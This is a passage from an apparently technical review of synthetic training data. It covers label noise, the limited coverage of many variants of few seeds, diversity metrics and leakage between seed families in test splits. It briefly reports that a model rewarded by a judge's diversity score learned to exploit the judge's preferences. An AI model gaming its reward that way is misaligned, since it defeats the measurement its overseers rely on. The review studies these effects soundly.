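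The effect of wrong reference answers also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated many wrong labels in mathematics and science, but Qwen on graph problems and Llama on mathematics got clearly worse once half the labels were wrong. The Llama models reached almost the same training reward however many labels were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much relevant material was in each model's pretraining data. Zhu and Kang found that even 10% wrong labels reduced the performance of a Qwen model trained specially for mathematics, so the two studies differ on how much error such a model can tolerate.

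A rise in score after training on bad labels is weak evidence that the labels were harmless. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but left a Llama model's score about the same or lower. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama, so its earlier training data probably included many of them.

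Memorised problems may not be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a partly trained OLMo-2 model an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random text instead of a problem, and rewarded its answers at random. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. There was nothing to solve and no correct answer to learn, so the training must have drawn out abilities the model already had. To measure the harm from wrong labels, a developer therefore has to compare the student with one trained on correct labels, not with the model before this training.

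### Wrong labels on variants of seeds

The reinforcement-learning studies described so far added errors to the rewards or labels of existing problems, and Lu and Smith used existing texts, so their findings concern label noise in general. Wang and colleagues tested variants directly in the HEAPA experiments. They replaced a chosen share of the answers to variants that their teacher had accepted, and left the seeds' labels unchanged. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks.

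| Variant labels deliberately made wrong | Score with DAPO-Math seeds | Score with OpenR1-Math seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.1 | 44.0 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| 3% | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| 5% | 48.2 | 41.6 |

An audit had already found that about one in a hundred labels in the top row's data was wrong. When Wang and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random starts, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points. The total losses of 2.9 and 2.4 points are therefore probably real, but some of the changes from one row to the next could be due to chance.

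Wang and colleagues call the decline gradual. Even with 5% of the variant labels corrupted, the student beat one trained by the ordinary method on the seeds alone, which scored 46.5 with one set of seeds and 39.9 with the other. But HEAPA also changes which problems the student practises. When they added variants to the ordinary method without that change, the scores were 46.4 and 41.0, a drop of 0.1 points and a gain of 1.1. In that simpler set-up, a one-point loss from wrong labels would cancel nearly all of the benefit.

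The decline is also steeper than the one Zhu and Kang measured, where making 10% of the labels wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points. The models, benchmarks and ways of making labels wrong all differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. HEAPA may contribute to the steeper decline by favouring problems that the student gets right only some of the time. A mislabelled problem can look like one of these if the student's answer sometimes matches the wrong label.

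Wang and colleagues varied how many labels were wrong, but did not compare scattered errors with errors clustered in particular kinds of problem, which a faulty labelling program produces. If the same 5% of wrong labels were concentrated in a few kinds of problem, they might teach the student a consistent mistake on those and do little harm to the rest. An average over seven benchmarks could easily hide this.

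## Why many variants of few seeds cover little

Even if every label is correct, a student model isn't trained on the kinds of problem missing from its data, and adding variants of the same seeds rarely fills those gaps. The seeds and the mutation operator determine which examples can appear, so generating more variants only trains the student on more of those examples.

### What a larger sample improves

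The generated distribution Q is the average over the n seeds of K(x | s), the probability that the operator turns seed s into x. Q does not depend on N, the number of variants. The variants are a sample from Q, so generating more of them only estimates Q more accurately. If 10% of examples under Q involve a discount, the share in a sample of 100 has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which falls to 0.3 points in a sample of 10,000. A sample of any size will contain no discounts if Q gives them zero probability.

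Suppose the developer draws the seeds at random from the task distribution P. Averaged over all the seeds that could have come up, Q equals

R(x) = Σ P(s) · K(x | s), summed over every possible seed s,

which is the distribution the developer would get by mutating every example in the task. Three gaps then separate the training set from the task:

- P differs from R if the operator distorts the examples it changes.
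- R differs from Q because the developer has only n seeds.
- Q differs from the training set because the developer has made only N variants.

Only a better operator closes the first gap, more seeds close the second, and more variants close the third. If the seeds are not a random sample of the task, for instance because the developer wrote down whatever came to mind, there is another gap that more seeds chosen the same way will not close.

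When an operator's variants stay close to their seeds, having few seeds can leave a very large part of the task uncovered. If a task has 1,000 equally common kinds of problem and every variant is the same kind as its seed, 165 random seeds cover an expected 15% of the kinds (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁵), whether the developer makes two variants of each seed or two thousand. Doubling the number of seeds raises the expected coverage to 28%.

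The same limit applies to training methods that spread each example over its surroundings. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) defines the vicinity of a training point as everything within a chosen distance of it. However many samples a developer takes, they all fall within that distance of one of the original training points.

A simple inequality connects this to the student's mistakes:

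error under P ≤ error under Q + d(P, Q),

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of examples. In the pens problem, pack-price questions make up 2% of P and all of Q, so d is at least 0.98. A student that answers every pack-price question correctly could still be wrong on the other 98% of the task. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reviews several results of this form, which differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the distributions. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) proves a related result about using synthetic data for testing, in which a distance term remains even with unlimited samples.

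These results give an upper limit on the student's error, and the actual error may be lower. If a pretrained student can already apply a discount, the lack of discount problems adds little to its error. The distance between P and Q therefore shows what the training data fails to ensure, and a developer has to train and test a student to find out how much this affects its error.

### The effective number of examples

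Variants of one seed resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent examples. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from each household. Their standard correction starts from the correlation r between two members of the same family on whatever quantity is being averaged. For N examples in families of size m, the variance of the average is

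(σ²/N) · [1 + (m − 1)r],

where σ² is the variance of a single example. The average is therefore as precise as one taken over

N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent examples, which is the *effective sample size*. If r is 0, it equals N. If r is 1, it equals the number of families. For any r above zero, it approaches n/r as the families grow, and no number of variants can push it past that limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the correction to safety tests whose prompts come from templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

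*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a much more extreme case from Rwanda, an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' Kinyarwanda descriptions of their symptoms into critical, urgent and routine. A generator made all 330,000 rows of the training corpus from 165 phrases. It leaves the phrase almost unchanged and adds an opening, a time expression, some context and a closing line. One phrase about a fever and a rash all over the body accounts for 446 rows, which differ in details such as whether the patient says hello and when the symptoms began. All 446 are labelled "urgent" because the phrase is.

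The average family has 2,000 rows. Bayizere did not estimate a correlation within families, so the two values of r in this table are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Rows per phrase | Total rows from 165 phrases | Effective size if r = 0.1 | Effective size if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 10 | 1,650 | 868 | 300 |
| 50 | 8,250 | 1,398 | 324 |
| 2,000 | 330,000 | 1,643 | 330 |
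| No limit | No limit | 1,650 | 330 |

The first ten variants of each phrase are worth having under either assumption. Going from 50 to 2,000 variants per phrase makes the corpus 40 times larger but raises its effective size by at most 18%. A corpus of 3,000 phrases with 50 variants each would be less than half as large as the one with 2,000 variants per phrase. Its effective size would be about 25,400 if r is 0.1 and 5,900 if r is 0.5.

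A dataset has no single correct value of r, because r depends on what is being averaged. The thousand price variants of the pens problem either all involve a discount or all do not, so r is 1 for that feature. The number of digits in the price varies freely, so r is close to 0. The formula also describes only how precise an average is. It assumes that the seeds are a fair sample of the task, so it does not measure the harm from a biased choice of seeds, and it does not directly predict a trained student's accuracy.

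Unequal family sizes lower the effective number further. The 17,942 rows in Bayizere's evaluation set come from nine sentences, and one sentence accounts for half the rows. If all the rows from a sentence behaved identically, the set would be equivalent to fewer than four equally weighted sentences. The "routine" class has only one sentence, so a perfect score on that class means the model classified one sentence correctly.

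### A requirement written in rows

The project's specification asked for a million training examples. An earlier version of the generator produced them in 130 seconds from 184 seed phrases in four languages, but the resulting corpus failed four of the specification's nine quality checks. One of the nine requires at least 3,000 distinct seed phrases in each language, and another allows no more than 50 rows per seed.

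The later inventory has 165 phrases, 2,835 fewer than the minimum, so no corpus made from it can pass, whatever its size. Reaching a million rows with at most 50 rows per phrase would take 20,000 phrases, or 19,835 more. The generator makes about 7,700 rows a second, while a person needs perhaps two or three minutes to write a phrase. At that assumed rate, writing the missing phrases would take 660 to 990 hours. Bayizere concludes that a target stated in rows controls how many rows are generated but not how many phrases are written, which is the slow part of the work.

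Seeds can be redundant before anyone mutates them, so counting them can overstate how many situations they cover. The 165 phrases include first-person and third-person versions of the same complaint, so they describe fewer than 165 situations. For three other languages, the project used a list of 2,400 clinical cues, 100 of which were repeats. Given the same cue twice, the author wrote the same sentence about 96% of the time. Bayizere defends the 3,000-phrase minimum by arguing that rows from one phrase are not independent, but no experiment has shown that this task needs that many phrases.

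The arithmetic about the specification is sound, but Bayizere has not tested the larger prediction that a model's performance depends on the number of seeds and hardly at all on the rows per seed. The planned experiment would hold the number of rows fixed, vary the number of seeds from 10 to 120, and evaluate every model on the same unseen seeds. The computer restarted partway through the first training run, which produced no measurement.

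Bayizere also names two cases in which the claim should fail. The first is an operator that changes an example's content or grammar instead of adding decoration around it, since its variants contain new information. The second is a task in which the decoration matters, such as judging how formal a message is. Most of the language-model operators described earlier fall somewhere between KinyaMed's templates and the first case, so their value of r could be much lower.

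### How coverage grows with repeated draws

Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, derive a curve for what happens when a developer keeps generating from a fixed set of seeds and a fixed teacher. They treat a task as a collection of features, such as individual skills, patterns of reasoning and types of answer. A feature with exposure probability q appears in any one draw with that probability, so the chance that k independent draws all miss it is

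(1 − q)ᵏ.

| Exposure probability q | Missed after 1 draw | Missed after 32 draws | Missed after 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 3.4% | Almost 0% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all features of the first sort appear within thirty-two draws, but almost none of the second sort do. A feature with q = 0 will never appear, no matter how many draws there are.

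In this work, each draw adds one teacher-written solution to every seed question, whereas in variant generation each draw is a new question. The same formula applies to any repeated sampling from a fixed distribution, with q as the probability that one draw contains the feature. The operator that changes only the price of pens never adds a discount, so q = 0 for that feature. An operator that prompts a language model to add a constraint will sometimes add a discount, so q is small but positive and more draws eventually help.

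To get from single features to a student's score, let feature i have exposure probability qᵢ and add wᵢ to the score once the student has seen it. The expected score after k draws is

S(k) = Σ wᵢ · [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ].

As k grows, S(k) approaches a ceiling S∞, which is the total weight of all features with qᵢ above zero. The distance still to go is

S∞ − S(k) = Σ wᵢ · (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ, summed over features with qᵢ > 0.

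With many features, an integral can replace the sum. Let h(q) be the amount of weight carried by features whose exposure probability is near q. Once k is large, the common features have all appeared and only those with very small q still contribute, and for these (1 − q)ᵏ is close to e^(−kq). If the weight of rare features follows a power law, h(q) ≈ c·q^(α−1) for small q, then

S∞ − S(k) ≈ ∫ e^(−kq) · c·q^(α−1) dq = c·Γ(α) · k^(−α),

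with the integral running from zero to infinity. Γ is the gamma function, so c·Γ(α) is a constant, A. The student's score is therefore

S(k) ≈ S∞ − A·k^(−α).

Under this curve, halving the distance to the ceiling takes 2^(1/α) times as many draws, which is four times as many if α is 0.5 and 16 times as many if α is 0.25. If every feature had the same q of 0.1, each draw would remove a tenth of the remaining distance, and the score would approach its ceiling quickly. The approach is slow because the rare features each have their own small q.

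The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- A single example is enough for the student to learn a feature, and further examples of it add nothing.
- The contributions of different features add up.
- The draws are independent, and the exposure probabilities stay the same throughout.
- The weight of rare features follows a power law.

With only the first three, the score still rises, flattens and has a ceiling. The fourth gives the curve its particular shape. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove the corresponding result for a model that attempts many problems repeatedly. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but the average failure rate follows a power law if the success probabilities have a power-law density near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. One model in their data eventually succeeded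 on every item, so it lacked this density near zero, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The first assumption is the hardest to believe. A student may need to see several part-pack questions before it learns to round up, and some of those may have wrong labels. Skills can also depend on each other, which would break the second assumption. Filters interfere with the third, because rejecting hard problems lowers q for whatever those problems contain. Guo and colleagues test only the overall curve, not the separate assumptions. Curves fitted to 16 or fewer solutions per question predicted the students' accuracy at 32 with an average error of 0.45 percentage points, but a straight line drawn against the logarithm of k did almost as well, at 0.54 points. A straight line has no ceiling, so the curve's fit is weak evidence that the students' accuracy was approaching one.

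The ceiling exists because some features have q = 0. Only changing the source can raise the ceiling. A new seed can contain a feature that no old seed could lead to, and a different teacher or operator can produce a feature that was previously unreachable.

### Measuring how narrow a set is

To measure coverage directly, developers need a list of the kinds of problem in the task and how common each is. They seldom have such a list, so they instead measure how varied the generated set is or compare the set with a reference sample.

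*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people mean by diversity. *Variety* is the number of categories in a dataset, *balance* is how evenly the examples are spread over them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from each other. Distribution narrowing can involve low variety, where some kinds of example are missing, or low balance, where some get too little weight. A set of a thousand questions about pen prices and one about pen discounts has twice the variety of the price questions alone, but very poor balance.

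Repeated word sequences are the easiest thing to count. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) divides the number of distinct word sequences of a given length by the number of all sequences of that length, so a repetitive set scores low. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) instead compresses the text and divides the compressed size by the original size. A ratio near zero indicates heavy repetition. Both measures take little compute and detect templates well, but they measure only wording.

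**Embedding spread** is meant to measure how much examples differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings should be close together. The most common measure of spread is the average distance between all pairs of points. This can rank datasets in the wrong order of coverage even when the embeddings are perfect. If half of a dataset is at each end of a line of length 1, the average distance between two random examples is 0.5. Spreading the examples evenly along the line lowers the average to 0.33, although they then cover far more of it.

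Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied one component of diversity at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives, and no measure did reliably well on all three components. Graph entropy, which measures the structure of a network built from the embedded sentences, did best overall. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. Results also depended on the embedding model, and one designed to detect writing style could not detect differences in meaning.

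It also matters which pairs a developer compares. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) made ten variants of each of 100 seed problems and averaged the distances within each family. This average measures how far an operator moves an example, which is useful for comparing operators, but not how much of the task the families cover together. The highest-scoring operator changed both the story's characters and the mathematics, and the score combines both changes.

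**The Vendi score** estimates how many different examples a set effectively contains. Start with a table M that gives the similarity of every pair of examples, from 0 to 1, with 1 for each example compared with itself. Divide it by the number of examples N and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N of the result, which are never negative and add up to 1. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, the score is

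exp(−Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ),

which is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. If all the examples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two examples have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the score is N. Ten families of identical variants, with no similarity between families, score exactly 10.

Because real variants are not identical, the Vendi score rises as more of them are added to each family. Suppose any two variants in the same family have a similarity of 0.9 and families still have nothing in common. Ten families of 100 variants then score about 22, and ten families of 1,000 score about 28. Both scores are far below the number of examples, so they still reflect the repetition. But the score has risen by about a quarter with no new kind of problem, so developers should compare Vendi scores only between sets of the same size.

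**Counts of distinct structures** ignore wording. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* reduces each solution of an arithmetic problem to its sequence of calculations and counts the distinct sequences. A sentence about selling nine eggs at $2 each, for example, becomes 9 × 2 = 18. To compare variants with different numbers, a developer would also have to replace the numbers with placeholders. All thousand price variants of the pens problem then become "count ÷ pack size × price", so they count as one structure. This method works for arithmetic but not for proofs or essays, which have no sequence of calculations to extract.

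### Separating fidelity from diversity

None of these measures compares the generated set with the task. A set of random sentences would score high on diversity but be useless for training. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference set to distinguish two ways a dataset can fall short. *Fidelity* is high if each generated example is close to something in the reference set, and *diversity* is high if the generated examples are spread over the reference set in the right proportions.

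Their starting point is the Wasserstein distance, W. Picture each dataset as a pile of sand whose grains are the embedded examples. W is the smallest average distance that the grains of the generated pile must travel to form the reference pile exactly. Let V be the average distance if each grain could simply go to the nearest reference point, even if that left other points with no sand. V can never be larger than W, because it drops the requirement to fill every point. Finally, let κ be the average distance between two random examples in the reference set, which puts the results on a common scale. Then

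fidelity = exp(−V/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − V)/κ)

fidelity × diversity = exp(−W/κ).

In a small example, the reference set has two equally common kinds of problem, at positions 0 and 10 on a line. Two random reference examples are 10 apart half the time, so κ is 5.

| Generated set | V | W | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at 1, half at 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
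| 90% at 0, 10% at 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| All at 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |

Every example in the second row differs slightly from real ones, but the set contains both kinds in the right proportions. The last set is missing half of the task, although each of its examples looks exactly like a real one. A developer who inspected examples one at a time would prefer the last set. The third set includes both kinds but still scores low on diversity because one kind makes up too little of it.

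Wang and colleagues tested the formulas on ten collections of academic papers and Wikipedia text, each with ten topics. As they added topics to the evaluated set, the diversity score rose in all ten collections, while fidelity showed no consistent trend. On synthetic school mathematics, diversity also rose with the number of seed problems and correlated closely with the test scores of student models trained on the data.

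For the mathematics data, the reference was a set of variants written by the language model, one for each original human-written problem. A language model's writing style differs from a person's, so using the original problems would have made the scores reflect differences in style as well as structure. With the variants, both sets of problems had the same style, and the remaining differences came mainly from the range of problems.

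This solution needs a broad set of problems to start with. If a developer builds the reference set from only 165 seeds, a high diversity score would show that the variants cover the seeds, but not whether they cover the task.

### Varied wording with repeated structure

A measure based on wording can rank two sets in the wrong order. For example, the seed "Pens cost £2 for 3; what do 12 pens cost?" can be paired with either of two other questions. The table counts two-word sequences, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

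| Second question | Distinct two-word sequences in the pair | Distinct procedures |
|---|---|---|
| "A stationer sells biros in threes at £2 a pack; how much is a dozen?" | 22 of 23 (96%) | 1 |
| "Pens cost £2 for 3; what do 12 pens cost after a £1 discount?" | 12 of 22 (55%) | 2 |

Both questions in the first pair need the same calculation, although they look much more varied than the questions in the second pair. The second pair shares most of its wording, but one question adds a new step. A filter that removed questions with too much shared wording would keep the question about the stationer and discard the one about the discount.

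In KinyaMed, the first-person and third-person versions of the fever phrase share only 40% of their words. The project's duplicate check requires at least 85%, so it would not have grouped them. They are in the same family only because the author recorded that they describe the same complaint.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in solutions to mathematics questions. People judged whether the solutions in each of 80 correct pairs used the same approach, for example both algebraic, or one algebraic and one geometric. Distances based on two-word sequences and on embeddings often did not match these judgments. Correct solutions to one problem share a lot of material whatever their approach, such as the conditions in the question, and this hides real differences. Rewording a solution also changes its distance from other solutions a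 lot without changing the approach. After light rewording, solutions with the same approach were further apart than solutions with different approaches.

The measures did usually score a set with two approaches as more varied than a set with one, but they were much less reliable at separating three approaches from two, or four from three. A very low score is therefore a fair warning of narrowing, but a high score is poor evidence of coverage. Lee and colleagues compared several solutions to one problem. A training set contains many problems, but rewording would distort the same measures there too.

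A language model acting as judge did better, agreeing with the human labels on 85% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 80%. A developer could use such a judge to group a sample of variants by the method each requires and count the groups, but would need to check the judge against human labels on each new type of problem.

Optimising a surface measure of diversity can make the underlying narrowing worse. Lee and colleagues examined a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for wording its solutions differently. Before training, 16 correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model contained 2.3 different approaches on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.8, and the method that rewarded varied wording reduced it to 1.5. Rewarding a judge's diversity score did not solve the problem either, because the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences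 instead of finding new approaches.

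## Experiments on generalisation to unseen problems

A diversity score can show that a training set is narrow. To measure how much the narrowness hurts performance, a developer has to train a student model and test it on problems that do not appear in its training data in any form. Such a test is harder to set up when the training data contains variants.

### Keeping families out of the test

Developers often build a test set by setting aside a random fifth of their examples. Suppose each seed has a family of ten examples, and each example goes into the test set independently with probability 0.2. A test question has no relative in the training data only if the other nine members of its family also land in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Nearly every test question therefore has a close relative in the training data. Splitting by seed prevents this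 by keeping each family entirely in one set.

In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) measured how much difference the split makes. They wanted to train models to spot faults in Java methods, which are short named blocks of code. They looked only at faults that cause a runtime exception, an error that arises while the program is running. Four public collections contained 3,202 real bugs, of which 938 caused exceptions of the right sort. The researchers kept only bugs that a developer had repaired within a single method, which left 170 pairs of faulty and repaired methods from 161 bugs. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 one or two of these pairs at a time and asked for a new pair with the same kind of mistake but different names, subject matter and logic. After checks, they had 4,275 synthetic pairs.

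In the main test, a model takes one real method as input and scores how likely the method is to be faulty. Eslamloo and Roy report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty method gets a higher score than a randomly chosen repaired one. The ROC-AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Training data | Model | ROC-AUC on real methods |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs, without relatives of the test bugs | Seven types | 0.55 to 0.61 |
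| Real pairs, split by bug | Random forest | 0.64 |
| Synthetic pairs, with relatives of the test bugs | Random forest | 0.83 |

Without the relatives, the random forest scored 0.57, or 0.59 when it also received the name of the exception to look for. With the relatives left in, its score was roughly four times as far above chance. The larger training set does not explain the difference, because a set of only 2,720 pairs that included relatives still gave 0.81. Copying does not explain it either, since even the synthetic method most similar to a seed shared less than half of its five-token sequences with that seed. An ordinary duplicate check would therefore have found nothing wrong. The individual predictions behind the 0.83 and 0.81 are no longer available, so nobody can recompute those scores.

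Most of the synthetic pairs had two parents, which could fall on opposite sides of the split. Eslamloo and Roy divided the real bugs into five groups, tested on one group at a time, and removed every synthetic pair with a parent in that group. This left between 2,609 and 3,355 pairs for training. The share of synthetic data lost grows quickly with the number of parents. If a fifth of the seeds go into the test set, a variant with one parent stays in training with probability 0.8, a variant with two parents with probability 0.64, and a variant whose prompt showed eight seeds with probability 0.17. A developer can avoid this loss by choosing the test seeds before generating any variants.

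With the relatives removed, a random forest trained on thousands of synthetic pairs did slightly worse than one trained on about 136 real pairs. But training data of any kind may not help much on this task, because whether a method is faulty often depends on what the rest of the program passes to it, and the model is given only the method. GPT-5.5, with no training on these data, was right 69.4% of the time and classified only 41.2% of the repaired methods as sound.

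A split by seed also cannot remove a shortcut that works in every family. In another task, models saw both versions of a method and picked the faulty one. CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small models pretrained on code, reached 70.4% and 74.8% on real bugs after training only on synthetic pairs from other seeds. But a rule that picks the shorter version scored 84.7%, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not add length, CodeBERT and CodeT5 scored 54.2% and 50.0%, which is close to guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.4%. The two trained models had probably learned mainly that repaired code is longer.

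### Sound labels and missing code

RXSynth also shows that a dataset can have fairly good labels and still leave out parts of its task. To check the labels, Eslamloo and Roy had GPT-5.5 write a small test program for each of 500 synthetic pairs. For 421 pairs (84.2%), the faulty method threw the stated exception at the place the repair had changed, and the repaired method did not. The true share of valid pairs may well be higher, since GPT-5.5 produced no usable input for 60 pairs, usually because the rules forbade it to fake the behaviour of other parts of the program. The confirmed share ranged from 100% for exceptions about out-of-range positions in a string to 53.2% for exceptions about objects in the wrong state.

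Some gaps in coverage come from the seeds, which contain no faults whose repair spans several methods, so the variants contain none either. Other gaps come from the teacher. Synthetic methods had about as many statements as their seeds when the seeds had fewer than 20, but only about four-fifths as many when the seeds had more than 25, even though most prompts gave a target length. They also contained less of the incidental code that surrounds a real fault. In methods that failed because a value was unexpectedly missing, type conversions appeared 0.07 times per method, compared with 0.46 in the real code.

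The seeds did make the variants more realistic. When GPT-4o wrote faulty methods of this type without seeing any real ones, their median length was three statements. With seeds and a target length, it was nine, the same as in the real code. Eslamloo and Roy conclude that seeded generation is good for filling in between known examples, and that to get broader coverage, people should collect seeds from the missing kinds of code before generating more from the old ones.

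### The same number of problems from more seeds

Bayizere planned to vary the number of seeds while keeping the number of training rows fixed, but never completed a run. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on school mathematics to test their diversity score. They made seven training sets from GSM8K, a collection of word problems with about 7,400 training examples, and kept each about that size.

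| Share of GSM8K used as seeds | Approximate number of seeds | Rewrites of each seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 |
| 0.2% | 15 | 499 |
| 0.5% | 37 | 199 |
| 1% | 74 | 99 |
| 2% | 148 | 49 |
| 5% | 370 | 19 |
| 10% | 740 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 rewrote the seeds at a high sampling temperature to encourage variety, and GPT-5.2 wrote step-by-step solutions. If an answer was not a positive whole number, GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in the problem until it was. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each set and tested it on GSM8K's own test problems. None of the test problems had served as a seed, so no family had problems in both the training and test data.

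Across the seven sets, the correlation between diversity score and test accuracy was 0.97. The correlation between fidelity and test accuracy was −0.67 and not statistically significant. Since the sets were the same size and came from the same teachers, the results are strong evidence that a set with more seeds and fewer rewrites of each trains a better student. They are weaker evidence for the diversity score itself, because Wang and colleagues varied the number of seeds, and any measure that rises steadily with that number would also correlate well with accuracy. They also took the seeds from the start of the GSM8K file and made only one set of each size. With only seven seeds, a different seven could have given a noticeably different result.

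In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues made another set with one rewrite of every GSM8K training problem and none of the originals. A student trained on this set did better than one trained on the original problems, and the result held for a model with three times as many parameters. Rewriting therefore does no visible harm when the seeds cover the task. It is less clear whether the rewritten problems are better, because the solutions changed too. People wrote the GSM8K solutions, while GPT-5.2 wrote the new ones, which could have helped the student by being clearer.

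### Twelve engineering drawings

In *SynthPID*, Prasad and Mahapatra (2026) had far fewer seeds. They trained models to read piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the valves, pumps and pipes of an industrial plant connect. Companies rarely release these drawings, and the one public benchmark contains 12. The mutation operator moves each symbol a little, replaces its picture with another of the same type, and redraws the pipes, but keeps every connection. About 12,000 attempts produced 665 drawings that passed the checks for duplicates.

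The score, from 0 to 100, measures how accurately a model recovers the connections. Models averaged 69.4 when trained on real drawings alone, 63.8 when trained on synthetic drawings alone, and 72.6 when trained on both. Prasad and Mahapatra cite an estimate of about 33 for a model trained on 2,000 drawings whose symbols a program had placed at random. They argue that realistic connections matter much more than realistic pictures.

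This evidence is weakened because the 12 test drawings also served as seeds. The models trained on real drawings were tested only on drawings held out of their training. Prasad and Mahapatra do not describe holding out the synthetic drawings made from the test drawings, which preserve the connections of their seeds. Some of the 63.8 score, and some of the 3.2-point gain from combining real and synthetic drawings, may therefore come from training on variants of the test drawings. RXSynth shows that this effect can be large.

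Prasad and Mahapatra also trained on different numbers of synthetic drawings. The score rose by 12.5 points between 100 and 400 drawings and by 5.1 points between 400 and 665. That is 6.3 points per doubling over the first range and 7.0 over the second, so there is no sign of a plateau yet. Prasad and Mahapatra do see a plateau, and suggest that more variants of the 12 seeds would add little. The gain per drawing did fall by more than half, but that is normal for training data of any kind. Collecting more seed drawings is still sensible advice, since perturbing the same 12 layouts cannot produce a new kind of plant.

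### New questions, more answers or evolved questions

Guo and colleagues' model of coverage predicts a ceiling for any fixed set of seeds. Their experiments compared three kinds of additional training data: new real questions, more answers to existing questions, and new questions that a model writes from existing ones. Most of the experiments concern repeated answers, so only part of the work tests mutation directly.

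Guo and colleagues used 1,833 mathematics questions and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. The main teacher was DeepSeek-V3.1 and the main student was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a second teacher and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a second student. The teacher answered each question repeatedly until it had 32 answers that a judge model accepted as matching the benchmark's answer. Students then trained on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these. They ran the main comparisons with three random starts and scored each student on eight attempts at every test question. The project took more than 500 training runs.

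Training on more answers per question improved accuracy, but with diminishing gains. In mathematics, the Llama student's accuracy rose from 29.3% with one DeepSeek answer per question to 38.6% with 32. With the weaker teacher, the Qwen student's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 33.8%. Every student made the same number of passes through its data, so those with 32 answers per question also trained for about 32 times as long as those with one. Changing the teacher also had a large effect. With 32 answers per question, the Qwen student reached 42.4% when DeepSeek wrote them, compared with 33.8% when the weaker teacher did.

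To compare more questions with more answers, Guo and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same. The mathematics experiment looked like this:

| Real questions used | Answers to each, smallest budget | Answers to each, largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,833 | 1 | 8 |
| About 917 | 2 | 16 |
| About 458 | 4 | 32 |
| Total examples | About 1,830 | About 14,700 |

Using all the mathematics questions was about as good as using a quarter of them with four times as many answers to each at the smallest budget, and better at the largest. In physics, using every question was best at all four budgets. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mixed science and mathematics questions from a much larger collection, using Qwen3-4B as the student. Training on one answer to each of up to 320,000 questions worked better than training on several answers to each of 80,000 or 160,000, and the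 advantage grew with the budget.

Guo and colleagues tested mutated questions using a version of Evol-Instruct. DeepSeek saw one original multiple-choice question at a time and wrote a new one in the same subfield and of similar difficulty. After filtering, there were about four times as many evolved questions as originals. With the same number of answers to each question, students trained on the evolved questions did better than students trained on the originals, but they also had four times as many examples. When Guo and colleagues equalised the totals by giving each original question four times as many answers, the students trained on the originals did better.

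This result counts against mutation but does not show that narrowing caused the loss. DeepSeek wrote the answers for the evolved questions, while the original questions came with the benchmark's own answers, so label error could account for some or all of the loss. The instructions also kept each new question close to its seed, and an operator that made larger changes might do better. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of question and this generation budget.

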